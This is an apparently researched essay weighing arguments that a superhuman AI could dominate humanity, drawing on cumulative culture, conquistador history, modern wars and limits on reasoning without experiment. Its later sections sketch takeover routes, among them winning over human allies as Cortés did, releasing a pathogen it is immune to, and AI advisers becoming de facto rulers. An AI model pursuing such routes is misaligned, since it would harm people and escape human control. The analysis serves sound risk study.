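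The volunteers were arranged in fourteen chains of five people. Each volunteer had five tries, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. The average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first person to about 146 for the fifth, and the highest possible speed was about 154. But the volunteers' understanding of the wheel did not improve. When the researchers showed them pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, the fifth person did no better than the first.

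In a second version, volunteers could also write down a theory for the next person. This did not produce faster wheels or better understanding overall. The theories usually covered only one of the two effects, and the people who inherited them tended to stop exploring the other.

The wheel was very easy to improve by trial and error because it had only four weights, every try gave an exact speed within a minute, and small changes usually had small effects. Each chain had 25 tries in all, and one patient person with that many might have done as well. A chain of volunteers seems very unlikely to arrive at a jet engine by trial and error. François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud (2020) argue in *The elephant in the room* that theories of cumulative culture neglect the ability to reason about physical objects, which people need even to see what is worth copying.

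Population size is the other part of the cultural explanation. In a larger population, more people have ideas, and fewer skills are lost because the last person who knew them died. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of tools that ten island societies used for fishing and gathering seafood around the time of early contact with Europeans. They chose islands and seafood so that the societies would face roughly the same problem. The table shows five of the ten societies.

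| Society | Population | Contact with other islands | Kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 |
| Yap | 4,791 | high | 43 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | high | 19 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | high | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 |

Larger societies tended to have more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. Across all ten societies, a population ten times as large had a little under twice as many kinds. The relationship is loose, though. The Trobriand Islands had more people than Yap but fewer than half as many kinds of tool.

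The sample has only ten societies, and Hawaii, with about fifteen times as many people as the next largest, strongly influences the result. Causation may also run the other way, because better fishing tools can feed more people. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues (2016) reject the idea in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that the models behind it make unrealistic assumptions about how people learn, and that studies of hunter-gatherers mostly find no such link.

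### What a clever newcomer would inherit

Individual minds and accumulated knowledge explain partly different things, and neither explanation works without the other. Individual minds explain why humans can have this kind of culture and chimpanzees can't, because language and careful imitation depend on a brain that can manage them. But accumulated knowledge explains the timing much better, because humans had the same brains throughout a history in which nearly everything happened late.

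Vinding concludes that it is misleading to liken AI's advantage over humans to humans' advantage over chimpanzees, because the comparison attributes a civilisation's achievements to one clever agent. A single brain achieves little in isolation, and today's human is the product of a long process that Vinding describes as "between and around brains". In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding sides with Hanson in expecting any rapid growth to spread across a whole economy of machines.

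Elsewhere Vinding imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would be no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People could improve their machines more quickly, but many engines and power plants already run at 15% to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so nobody could double that efficiency more than once or twice. This limits how much cheaper energy could become, but it is much less of a limit on power over others, which can come from building more machines or from a weapon that nobody else has. Neither requires a more efficient engine.

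Vinding also doubts that ability can extend as far above the best humans as it does below them. In chess, a beginner has a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen's peak rating is 2,882, and a perfect player would have an estimated rating of about 3,600. Carlsen is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But the remaining gap would still be decisive in a contest, because a player 700 points behind can expect to win only about 1.5% of the time.

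The main reply to Vinding is that an AI would start with most of the knowledge that humans took 300,000 years to accumulate, because language models learn from a large part of what people have written. It would also keep and spread what it learned far better than people can. A human expert needs twenty years or more of education, and most of that knowledge is lost when the expert dies. A developer can copy a trained AI in hours, and every copy knows everything the original knew. If culture was the source of human power, these are very large advantages, so the cultural explanation supports step 4, the claim that an AI could produce and use technology much faster than humans did.

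A larger population of AIs would also help, though perhaps less than its size suggests. If the pattern from Oceania held for AIs, a population a thousand times larger would have only six or seven times as many kinds of tool. Ten islands are weak evidence for that extrapolation, and the pattern describes how many kinds of tool a society has at one time, not how fast it invents new ones. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a million copies of an AI would make a million times as much progress.

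The wheel experiment could support either side. If technology advances mainly because people try things and keep what works, then an AI must try things too, and thinking faster will not shorten the trials. But anyone who knows enough mechanics can calculate a good arrangement of the weights without rolling the wheel. Human technology may have developed slowly because, for most of history, nobody understood it well enough to calculate good designs. An AI that understood more would then need fewer trials, and the slow pace of human progress would be poor evidence of how fast an AI would advance.

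The head start is limited because some knowledge is not in any text. Burke and Wills could read, but that didn't help them at Cooper Creek, because what they needed to know was in the unwritten skills and habits of the people who lived there. Much industrial skill is also unwritten, and an AI would have to learn it from workers or rediscover it.

Humanity would also still have everything the AI had inherited. Unlike moas, which had no technology to use against armed settlers, people would have the same science as the AI, along with factories and armies. The AI could gain dominance only through what it added, so how much it added and how quickly would matter far more than the distance between humans and apes.

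### What evolution was selecting for

People debating AI also cite the human leap as evidence that ability itself can rise abruptly. Christiano responds that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, though this is only part of his argument. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls his argument the changing selection pressures argument and says it has received too little scrutiny for one so influential.

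A chimpanzee's success depends on things like finding fruit and getting along with other chimpanzees, and very little on making technology or passing on knowledge. Christiano thinks evolution has therefore hardly selected for the last two abilities, so it should be no surprise if some simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at them. Selection for learning suddenly becomes strong once a species has some useful culture, because individuals who learn well from others then have more surviving children.

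Horse breeding works similarly. If breeders select for speed for two hundred years, their horses gradually become faster. If buyers then start to want jumpers, the first few generations may improve at jumping very quickly, because breeders had not yet made the easy gains. A record of jump heights alone would show a long flat line and then a sharp rise. Christiano thinks human technology looks abrupt for the same reason, and that AI will improve more smoothly at whatever its developers work on all along.

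In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, AI researcher Quintin Pope reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die because genes can't carry it. Culture let humans keep what they learned, which produced a huge gain that had long been available. AI training already keeps what a model learns, so Pope sees no comparable gain to be had there. His conclusion is less certain for what AIs learn after training. If thousands of copies each learn something on the job and then lose it, a way to keep and combine those lessons might produce a similar but smaller gain.

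Both arguments are about how quickly ability develops. They weaken the human case as evidence for a sudden jump in ability, but they don't reduce what an AI could do once it was far better than people at engineering. Smooth progress can also be fast, as in Davidson's model.

If Christiano is right that steady improvement comes from steady selection, the abilities most likely to appear abruptly are those that developers are not selecting for. Companies train their systems to write software and do research, but they have much less reason to train them to run factories in secret or outmanoeuvre a government. Gradual progress in science would therefore give little assurance that these other abilities would develop gradually too.

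## What technological gaps have decided in human wars

Wars between human groups are a closer analogy to a conflict between humanity and an AI than the extinction of the moas is, because both sides have technology and one side's is better. According to step 2 of the argument, modest technological gaps have often decided such wars.

Kokotajlo (2020) defends this claim in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* with three conquests from the early sixteenth century. He was answering people who concluded that because a new AI would start in a laboratory with very little money or equipment, it would need almost godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world.

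### Three small armies

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Mexica, who led the Aztec empire, ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000. Cortés allied with peoples who resented Mexica rule, above all the Tlaxcalans, and entered the city that November. In the summer of 1520 its people drove the Spaniards out and killed between 400 and 600 of them as they fled along the causeways. Cortés came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. The city fell in August, 28 months after he landed.

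Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, 168 by Kokotajlo's count and 167 according to Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). In November 1532 they ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa among 5,000 to 6,000 of his guards and took him hostage. Pizarro collected a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, then executed Atahualpa. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, 190 Spaniards held the city of Cuzco for a year against an army of more than 100,000, although they had native allies by then. Other Inca forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not finish the conquest until 1572.

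Afonso de Albuquerque fought for Portugal in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Portugal wanted to seize the ports that controlled the trade there and keep everyone else out. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510, lost it within months and then retook it. He captured Malacca in 1511, but his attack on Aden in 1513 failed, so the Red Sea stayed open to his rivals. He secured Hormuz only in 1515. Kokotajlo's claim that he had completed the plan by 1513 is therefore too generous. Still, these conquests were remarkable for a small, distant kingdom, and Goa remained Portuguese until 1961.

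Kokotajlo's main lessons for AI are that a force can start with a tiny fraction of the world's power and quickly conquer large parts of it, and that it can do so with technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better" than its enemies'. He adds that the conquerors knew little about the places they invaded and spent much of their time fighting one another.

Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains the results. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them and gone home. He thinks the Spaniards also had the advantage of experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro questioned Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat.

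### Steel against obsidian

The Spanish advantage over the Mexica was very large when measured in years of technological progress, even if it seems modest by other measures. Mexica warriors wore cotton armour and fought with weapons of wood and obsidian, a volcanic glass. Europeans had been making iron weapons for well over two thousand years and had fought on horseback for almost as long.

In the discussion after a talk he gave in 2020, Kokotajlo said that a list of the conquerors' equipment would have led him to expect them to beat a force perhaps ten times their size. They actually defeated empires about ten thousand times bigger. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's guess about how much a given technological gap would matter in war, but it doesn't show that a small gap is enough to win.

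Counting the years between two sides' technology is also an uneven measure of military advantage, because warfare changed more in the century after 1850 than in a thousand years of ancient or medieval invention. If an AI produced a century of progress in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might, the resulting gap could give a larger military advantage than the one between Spain and Mexico did.

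Albuquerque had only a modest technological advantage. Portuguese ships, armour and guns were better than his enemies', but his enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. He took ports and left the empires behind them alone, while Cortés and Pizarro, whose technology was millennia ahead of their enemies', conquered whole empires. Together, the three cases suggest that a larger technological gap makes larger conquests possible.

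Sometimes a less impressive technology was the most useful. Before reading a long history of the conquests, Kokotajlo recorded a ranking of the conquistadors' technologies, with steel armour first, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns. Afterwards he put horses first and thought that the boats Cortés built on the lake around Tenochtitlan might deserve a higher place than he had given them. He published the result in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. The historian Camilla Townsend also rates horses highly in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), writing that three of them could turn a desperate situation into a rout.

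Townsend and Kokotajlo disagree about armour. Townsend says that Mexica archers shot six times as fast as a Spaniard could fire a gun, but that metal armour made the Spaniards nearly impervious to arrows. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, says that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cotton, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

The value of this equipment depended on the terrain. Cortés lost hundreds of Spaniards in one night on the narrow causeways of Tenochtitlan, where horses could not manoeuvre. Later, in his final campaign, he fought on open ground for several weeks before losing a single Spaniard.

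### Smallpox

The main objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that the Aztecs fell mostly because of disease. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan late in 1520, between the Spaniards' expulsion and their return, and killed the Mexica ruler and a great many of his people. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* states the common view that the epidemic left the Aztecs unable to defend themselves. If so, the conquest is weak evidence that a technological gap can decide a war.

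Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that small forces can win in this way "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims had been correct.

Kokotajlo's reasons vary in quality. One is that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, including prominent Tlaxcalans. Hoffman agrees and adds that Cortés could replace dead allied leaders with men loyal to him. Enough Mexica warriors survived to fight a bitter three-month siege. Hoffman also mentions doubts that smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, although some epidemic had killed their previous emperor and helped start a civil war. Kokotajlo also argues that disease gave Albuquerque no advantage, since people in Asia had long lived with the same illnesses. That is true, but it is a weaker reason because Albuquerque did not conquer an empire.

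Kokotajlo also argues that Cortés had ruled all Mexico through the captive emperor Moctezuma for several months before the epidemic. Townsend gives good reasons to doubt this. The story comes from Cortés, who had sailed without permission and needed to impress his king. Spanish law allowed the king to annex a country only if it submitted voluntarily or lost a just war, so it helped Cortés to report that Moctezuma had submitted early and that his people had then rebelled. During the months of his supposed rule, Cortés made no effort to tell the outside world of his success. One of his captains recalled that nobody could go a musket-shot from their quarters without permission.

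Townsend thinks Cortés was a guest for most of that time and seized Moctezuma only around April 1520, when a rival Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés. If she is right, the Spaniards never securely controlled the city until after smallpox had struck it. Kokotajlo's notes rely on a nineteenth-century history by William Prescott, and more recent historians' accounts differ greatly from his. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of several newer books, says these books also avoid popular explanations based on technology and disease.

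Kokotajlo's estimate is more cautious than his retraction. He concludes that without smallpox, Cortés would definitely have had more than a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%, so the epidemic could still have decided the war.

### The other ninety-nine in a hundred

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argues that a few hundred Spaniards did not conquer anyone by themselves. The Spanish routinely looked for native allies. Cortés brought 200 Cubans to Mexico, and Pedro de Alvarado entered Guatemala in 1524 with thousands of warriors from central Mexico. At the siege of Cuzco, the 190 Spaniards had somewhat fewer than 1,000 Andean allies at first and more than 4,000 later. Restall thinks that disease, divisions among native peoples and Spanish steel largely explain the conquests, and that most expeditions would probably have failed if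 any one of the three had been missing.

Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or lost without allies, but she asks why the allies stayed. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés when he first arrived. He burned more than ten of their villages, one of which had over three thousand houses by his count, and guarded his camp so closely that they could not do the same to him. The Tlaxcalans made peace and became his most important supporters. Townsend thinks native leaders saw that their towns could not survive Spanish attacks and that more Spaniards could always come by sea. She considers the defeat of the Mexica inevitable, whether by Cortés or by a later expedition.

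These accounts are more compatible than they seem. The allies supplied nearly all the soldiers, and Spanish technology gave them a reason to join and stay. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Mexica for decades without taking their capital, so the Spaniards clearly changed the balance of power. Yet Spain, not the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling Mexico. A small party with a unique ability can apparently lead a coalition while doing little of the fighting.

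In his talk, Kokotajlo similarly describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror doesn't have to defeat every rival at once, because each victory brings more allies for the next battle and some rivals change sides without a fight.

Historians still have to rely heavily on what the winners wrote. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall calls European accounts of the conquest "mythistories", which The New York Review of Books explains are stories that start from real events and reshape them for political gain. Anyone who uses Cortés as a model of how a cunning minority takes over is therefore relying partly on accounts Cortés wrote to promote himself.

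### Where European weapons did not win

Hoffman calculates that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% by 1914, counting former colonies such as the United States. He attributes this mainly to gunpowder technology, which Europeans kept improving because they were constantly at war with one another. But he defines that technology to include tactics, training, supply and administration, because he thinks it must cover "everything that made victory more likely". That definition is so broad that it is hard to see what victory technology could fail to explain.

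In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. He attributes their expansion to disease in the Americas, their deference to strong rulers in Asia and Africa, and their command of the sea, which they gained largely because the great Asian empires cared much more about land. A review in the New York Journal of Books says the book reads like a refutation of Hoffman.

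Sharman seems to have the stronger case on Asia and Africa. Portugal held ports in India for centuries without threatening the Mughal empire. In 1578 the king of Portugal led an army into Morocco, where it was destroyed and he was killed. Much of the 35% that Hoffman counts in 1800 lay in the Americas or in thinly populated Siberia. The East India Company's decisive victory at Plassey in 1757 depended on an enemy commander who had secretly agreed to change sides, and the British needed nearly another century to subdue the subcontinent.

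In *Power over Peoples* (2010), Daniel Headrick explains this uneven record by arguing that a technology gives its owners power in a particular environment, and that they may lose this power when they leave it. Portuguese ships dominated the open ocean but did badly in the Red Sea, where the Ottomans could use galleys close to their own shores. In tropical Africa, malaria killed so many Europeans that better weapons hardly mattered until quinine came into regular use in the nineteenth century. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback, drove the Spaniards out of much of their land around 1600 and kept their independence until the 1880s.

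Unlike the Mexica, the Mapuche had time to learn how to fight the Spanish. A technological lead matters most when the first war settles the outcome, because the weaker side then has no later chance to adapt.

### Steamships, machine guns and thermal sights

Industry gave Europeans much clearer victories. In the First Opium War, Britain attacked China with steamships that could tow warships up rivers, while many Chinese soldiers carried matchlocks, which fire by means of a burning cord and which European armies had replaced with flintlocks around 1700. European armies began replacing flintlocks with percussion muskets only in the late 1830s, so some of Britain's own troops still carried the older design. During a rainstorm in 1841, Chinese villagers surrounded a company of Indian soldiers whose flintlocks would not fire in the wet, and marines with percussion muskets, which worked in the rain,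 had to rescue them.

At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener defeated about 50,000 followers of the Khalifa, the ruler of Sudan, by midday. Kitchener had machine guns, modern rifles, artillery and gunboats. Most of his opponents had spears and swords, and their rifles were mostly older.

The technological gap was much smaller in 1991, when a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. The main American tank had entered service in 1985, and Iraq's best tank, the Soviet T-72, in the early 1970s.

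The table lists these wars alongside two battles that the side with better weapons lost. The gaps are rough estimates based on when each side's main weapons first came into use, and the death counts are approximate.

| Conflict | Gap in weapons | Deaths on the better-armed side | Deaths on the other side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Opium War, 1839–42 | about 140 years in muskets | 69 in battle, more from disease | at least 3,000 | Britain |
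| Isandlwana, 1879 | 50 years or more | 1,300 | 1,000 or more | Zulu kingdom |
| Adwa, 1896 | small | 6,000 | 4,000 or more | Ethiopia |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 20 years in rifles, centuries for spears | 48 | 11,000 | Britain and Egypt |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 10 to 15 years | 240 | probably tens of thousands | US-led coalition |

The Gulf War looks like the best evidence that a technological gap of ten or fifteen years can be decisive. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle calculates that the coalition lost fewer than one in 3,000 of its 795,000 troops, less than a twentieth of Germany's loss rate when it invaded Poland and France.

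But Biddle thinks technology explains this result only when combined with a large difference in skill. Many Iraqi crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles did not stop American shells, and they showed gunners where to aim. Iraqi units also failed to post sentries far enough forward to warn them of an attack. American thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and blowing sand, let skilled crews exploit these mistakes.

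Biddle tested the idea with computer simulations of one of the war's tank battles. American losses stayed very low only if the Americans had their advanced equipment and the Iraqis made their mistakes. If the Iraqis prepared their positions properly, the equipment protected the Americans much less. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle extends the argument to the whole twentieth century. He argues that armies since 1918 have been able to survive very advanced weapons if they knew how to disperse, hide and move under covering fire, and have suffered terribly if they didn't.

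This makes the Gulf War weaker evidence for step 2, but it may not reassure anyone who fears AI. An AI with superhuman engineering ability might also be good at directing troops or drones, and so have both of Biddle's ingredients. If it were brilliant at designing weapons but poor at tactics, a competent human army might survive a ten-year technological gap fairly well.

### When the better-armed side lost

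At Isandlwana, about 20,000 Zulu warriors overran a British camp of 1,800 soldiers who had modern breech-loading rifles and two cannons. The British commander had divided his force and had not fortified the camp, and his scouts did not find the approaching Zulu army until very late. Less than six months later, the British returned with more men, fought in a tight formation and destroyed Zulu power. A careless army can lose a battle despite a technological lead of half a century, but Britain could recover from the loss and try again.

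Ethiopia won both the battle of Adwa and its war with Italy. The emperor Menelik had spent years buying rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including Italy, and he brought about 100,000 men, many of them with modern rifles, against an Italian army of under 18,000. Italy was far more industrial, but this did not help its soldiers against an enemy that had bought modern weapons. When Italy invaded again in 1935, it used aircraft and poison gas, which Ethiopia could not buy in any quantity, and took the capital in seven months. The occupation still lasted only five years.

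In Vietnam, the United States had helicopters, heavy bombers and almost complete control of the air over the south. It won most of the large battles. About 58,000 Americans died, and the Vietnamese government later put its own side's military deaths at 1.1 million. American troops left in 1973, and the south fell two years later. The communist side had Soviet and Chinese weapons, but it was well behind in nearly every kind of technology. It won largely because it was willing to keep fighting longer.

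The first months of a war can be misleading, as they were in Afghanistan. In 2001 a few hundred American special forces soldiers and intelligence officers, supported by bombers, fought beside perhaps 15,000 Afghan allies. Kabul fell in a little over five weeks. As in Mexico, a small foreign force with much better technology tipped the balance in a local war. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, after almost twenty years of fighting enemies who had drones, satellites and night vision.

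### Battles, territory and lasting control

Technology helps more with winning battles than with holding territory or keeping lasting control. Better weapons kill soldiers and destroy machines, but holding territory takes enough people, or local allies, to garrison it. Lasting control also requires most of the population to obey when no soldier is watching, and weapons contribute much less to that.

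| Country | Early victory | Time it took | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Fall of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 28 months from landing | The last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697 |
| Peru | Capture of Atahualpa, 1532 | One day | Inca resistance ended in 1572 |
| China | Treaty of Nanking, 1842 | About 3 years | Britain gained Hong Kong and trading rights but never governed China |
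| Sudan | Omdurman, 1898 | Two and a half years of campaigning | Britain and Egypt ruled until 1956 |
| Afghanistan | Fall of Kabul, 2001 | 5 weeks | The Taliban returned in 2021 |

The times in the third column also leave out deployment, which often took longer than the fighting. Kitchener's battle at Omdurman took a morning, but his army first had to build a railway across the Nubian Desert to supply itself. Machine guns had existed for years by then, but the army still had to get enough of them to Omdurman.

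Dominance is closest to lasting control. By that standard, Spain dominated central Mexico within a few years and Peru within about forty, while the United States never dominated Afghanistan. China is harder to classify because Britain prevailed on trade, which it had fought over, without trying to run the country. A conqueror with limited aims needs to control much less, which also helped Albuquerque.

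### How often it worked

Famous conquests are a biased sample, because people remember successful conquerors like Cortés and forget the expeditions that failed. Kokotajlo anticipates this objection, explaining that he did not know about Albuquerque when he began writing and found him only because Cortés and Pizarro had led him to look for a third conqueror. He also points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. When asked about failures, he guessed that between six and a dozen Spanish parties had explored the Americas, found little and died.

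Centralised empires seem to have been easier for the Spaniards to take over than scattered peoples, much as the emus were hard to defeat because they scattered. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed about 300 men in Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto took more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539 and conquered nothing. The Spaniards needed about twenty years to establish themselves in Yucatán. These places had no emperor to seize and no capital whose fall would bring everyone else to terms.

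The stronger side's advantage looks less dramatic in larger samples of wars. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined conflicts since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other in population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 71% of them. Its share of wins fell from 88% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 45% after 1950. Strength here means size, not technology, so this isn't a direct test of step 2, but in most of the later wars the stronger side also had much better weapons.

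Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson come closer to testing the effect of technology itself in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), a study of 286 insurgencies since 1800. They found that governments have become much less likely to win, and that armies with more vehicles did worse. Armoured vehicles made armies stronger against other armies, but soldiers in them learn very little about the people they are trying to govern. Soldiers used to learn who lived in a village because they had to march through it and buy food there.

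The historical record supports a narrower claim than step 2. Technological gaps have often been decisive in battles and in wars between governments, but it is too strong to say they have often been decisive for dominance. A lead of ten or fifteen years can produce overwhelming victories in battle if the other side is also less skilled. States with a lead of a century or more have usually won wars against other states, though not always quickly. No lead has reliably brought lasting control over people who kept resisting and had somewhere to hide or someone to supply them. The fastest conquests of large states took months or a few years, and almost all of them depended on local allies.

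### What an AI could copy from Cortés

Local allies are the feature of these wars that carries over most easily to AI. An AI would not need to build an army if it could supply one side in a human conflict with better plans and weapons. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers gradually become the real rulers of the winning side. He adds that an AI might not need new physical technology, since better software for drones, missile defence, cyberattacks and propaganda could be enough.

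An AI could also benefit from surprise. Atahualpa walked into an ambush because nobody he knew had ever met people like Pizarro. Humans have no experience of fighting an AI, and they might misjudge how boldly it would act. But they have at least been discussing the possibility for decades, whereas the Incas had no warning. Today's governments are also at least as centralised as the Aztec and Inca empires were, which may make them easier to take over from the top.

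An AI would also be immune to disease, because pathogens cannot infect software. It could therefore release a pathogen without endangering itself, although it would still need people to keep its power stations running until it had machines to replace them.

Cortés also had a base that his enemies could not reach, which an AI might lack. The Mexica could kill every Spaniard in Mexico, but they could not cross the ocean to attack Spain, and more Spaniards kept arriving. An AI's computers would be in its enemies' countries and run on electricity from their grids. The AI could copy itself elsewhere, but each copy would need hardware that people could find and switch off. Its opponents might also have AIs nearly as good, whereas Moctezuma and Atahualpa could not match Spanish weapons.

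The defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan are also imperfect guides to a war with an AI. The United States left both countries because its voters tired of the wars and it could go home safely. An AI fighting for its survival would have no voters and nowhere safe to retreat to. It might also not want to govern anyone. If it needed only power stations, chip factories and the mines that supply them, it could ignore the villages and hills where occupying armies have usually failed, as Albuquerque ignored the interior of India. But the power stations, factories and mines would still need workers, and until robots could replace them, the AI would have the same problem as other occupiers of making people obey.

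## How far reasoning can replace experiment

How quickly an AI could design better weapons for one side in a human war depends largely on how much it has to test. If it could work out new technology almost entirely by thinking, it might fit centuries of human invention into weeks. But if it had to build and try each design before improving it, the time spent on experiments would limit how much its faster thinking could speed up the work, as Amdahl's law implies.

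### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made the boldest claim for what reasoning can do without experiment in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times more common than on ours. One night the stars start to flicker in a code, which turns out to contain something like a single frame of video from another universe. The next frame arrives ten years later. With so long to think about each frame, people work out much of the other universe's physics from the first few.

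The humans eventually conclude that their universe is a simulation on the aliens' computers, and that the aliens are not very bright. They talk their way onto the aliens' internet, study alien science and trick someone into assembling molecular machines for them. All this takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the aliens.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used very little of the information in what he saw. He writes that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely.

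Yudkowsky argues that an ideal reasoner would need far less data than human scientists do. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and on average each additional bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining hypotheses. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore pick one hypothesis out of a million, and three webcam frames contain millions of bits. But his ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, which would take infinite computing power.

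The story also relies on the humans running about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, so that they live through half a billion years in three days. At the 10,000 times human speed that Yudkowsky and Soares use now, half a billion years of thought would take 50,000 years. The humans in the story still rely on experiments. They read the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did.

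A computational physicist writing as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the claim about the apple is wrong, or at least misleading. In titotal's view, three frames alone would not be enough to deduce even Newton's law of gravity. It is hard to see how the footage could favour Einstein's theory over Newton's, since near the Earth's surface their predictions for a falling apple differ by something like one part in a billion, which no webcam can measure. Yudkowsky claimed only that a superintelligence would list relativity among its hypotheses, which is much easier than finding out that relativity is true.

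titotal grants that an AI that can read the internet would not have to deduce any of this. It could look up all the physics that engineers ordinarily use, but it would still have to work out how to use those laws to make a machine that works.

### Mercury's orbit and the human genome

Yudkowsky and Soares take a milder position in the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a superintelligence would sometimes have to wait for physical tests, but they expect it to keep finding ways to need fewer. It could combine many tests into one complicated experiment and separate the results afterwards, build equipment that runs experiments faster, or list its ten best guesses and design a device that works whichever of them is true. GPS engineers did something similar when they prepared their satellites to run with or without Einstein's correction to the clocks.

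The Human Genome Project is a good example of people speeding up the slowest part of their work. It was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, having done most of the mapping in the last two years with better methods. Still, the project took 13 years, so the better methods shortened the schedule by only 13%.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as an example of getting by with little data. Astronomers tested general relativity during the solar eclipse of 1919 by measuring how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this test came eight years after the theory, but that the wait did not delay real progress because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

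The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein published a prediction for the bending of starlight that was only half the correct value. He doubled it in November 1915, when he finished the theory, before anyone had measured the effect. He found this large error by reasoning, which supports the argument that reasoning can replace experiment. But he could check the finished theory against Mercury only because astronomers had tracked the planet precisely for generations. An AI would inherit many observations like that, but fewer about machines that nobody has built.

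### A thousand times more work per electron

titotal's broader objection is that knowing the laws of physics does not make it possible to calculate what they imply. Nearly all of chemistry follows from one equation, Schrödinger's, which describes how electrons behave. Solving it exactly is hopeless for all but the smallest systems.

Exact calculation is difficult because electrons repel one another, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are. The calculation has to store a number for every possible arrangement of the electrons. Suppose a physicist divides space into a coarse grid, with ten points in each of three directions. One electron can then be in 1,000 places, and two electrons have a million possible arrangements. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. These have 1,000^28 = 10^84 possible arrangements, more than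 the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Thinking faster hardly helps with simulating electrons, because each extra electron multiplies the work by a thousand. A computer a thousand times more powerful could handle only one more electron.

Physicists therefore use approximations, which give up some accuracy to save time. titotal compares two of them for calculating a material's band gap, a property that determines the colour of an LED and much of how a transistor works. Calculations with ten times as many electrons take about a thousand times as long with the faster method and ten thousand times as long with the more accurate one. If a supercomputer needs one minute for 100 electrons with the faster method, the times are roughly as follows.

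| Electrons | Cheaper method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

In the comparison titotal uses, the method that needs less computation often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more, and even the better method was off by 8% for diamond. Nobody can be sure in advance how large an approximation's error will be for a new material. Researchers typically use the calculations to narrow thousands of candidates to a few, which they then make and measure.

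An AI might find better approximations, if they exist. titotal doesn't rule this out but asks how anyone could be confident of it, since there may be a mathematical limit to how accurate a quick calculation can be. Equations also leave out some facts about real materials, so even a perfect calculation for pure silicon can't show which impurities a particular piece contains.

This is a strong argument that no AI could predict everything, but a much weaker one that an AI couldn't design new machines, because an engineer only has to predict the machines she chooses to build. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, argues that even systems too complicated to predict in full always contain "pockets" with simple regularities, which let a mind predict what will happen there without simulating every detail. Engineers build bridges from steel beams partly because beams are predictable. A superhuman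 engineer would presumably know of many more materials and components that behave predictably.

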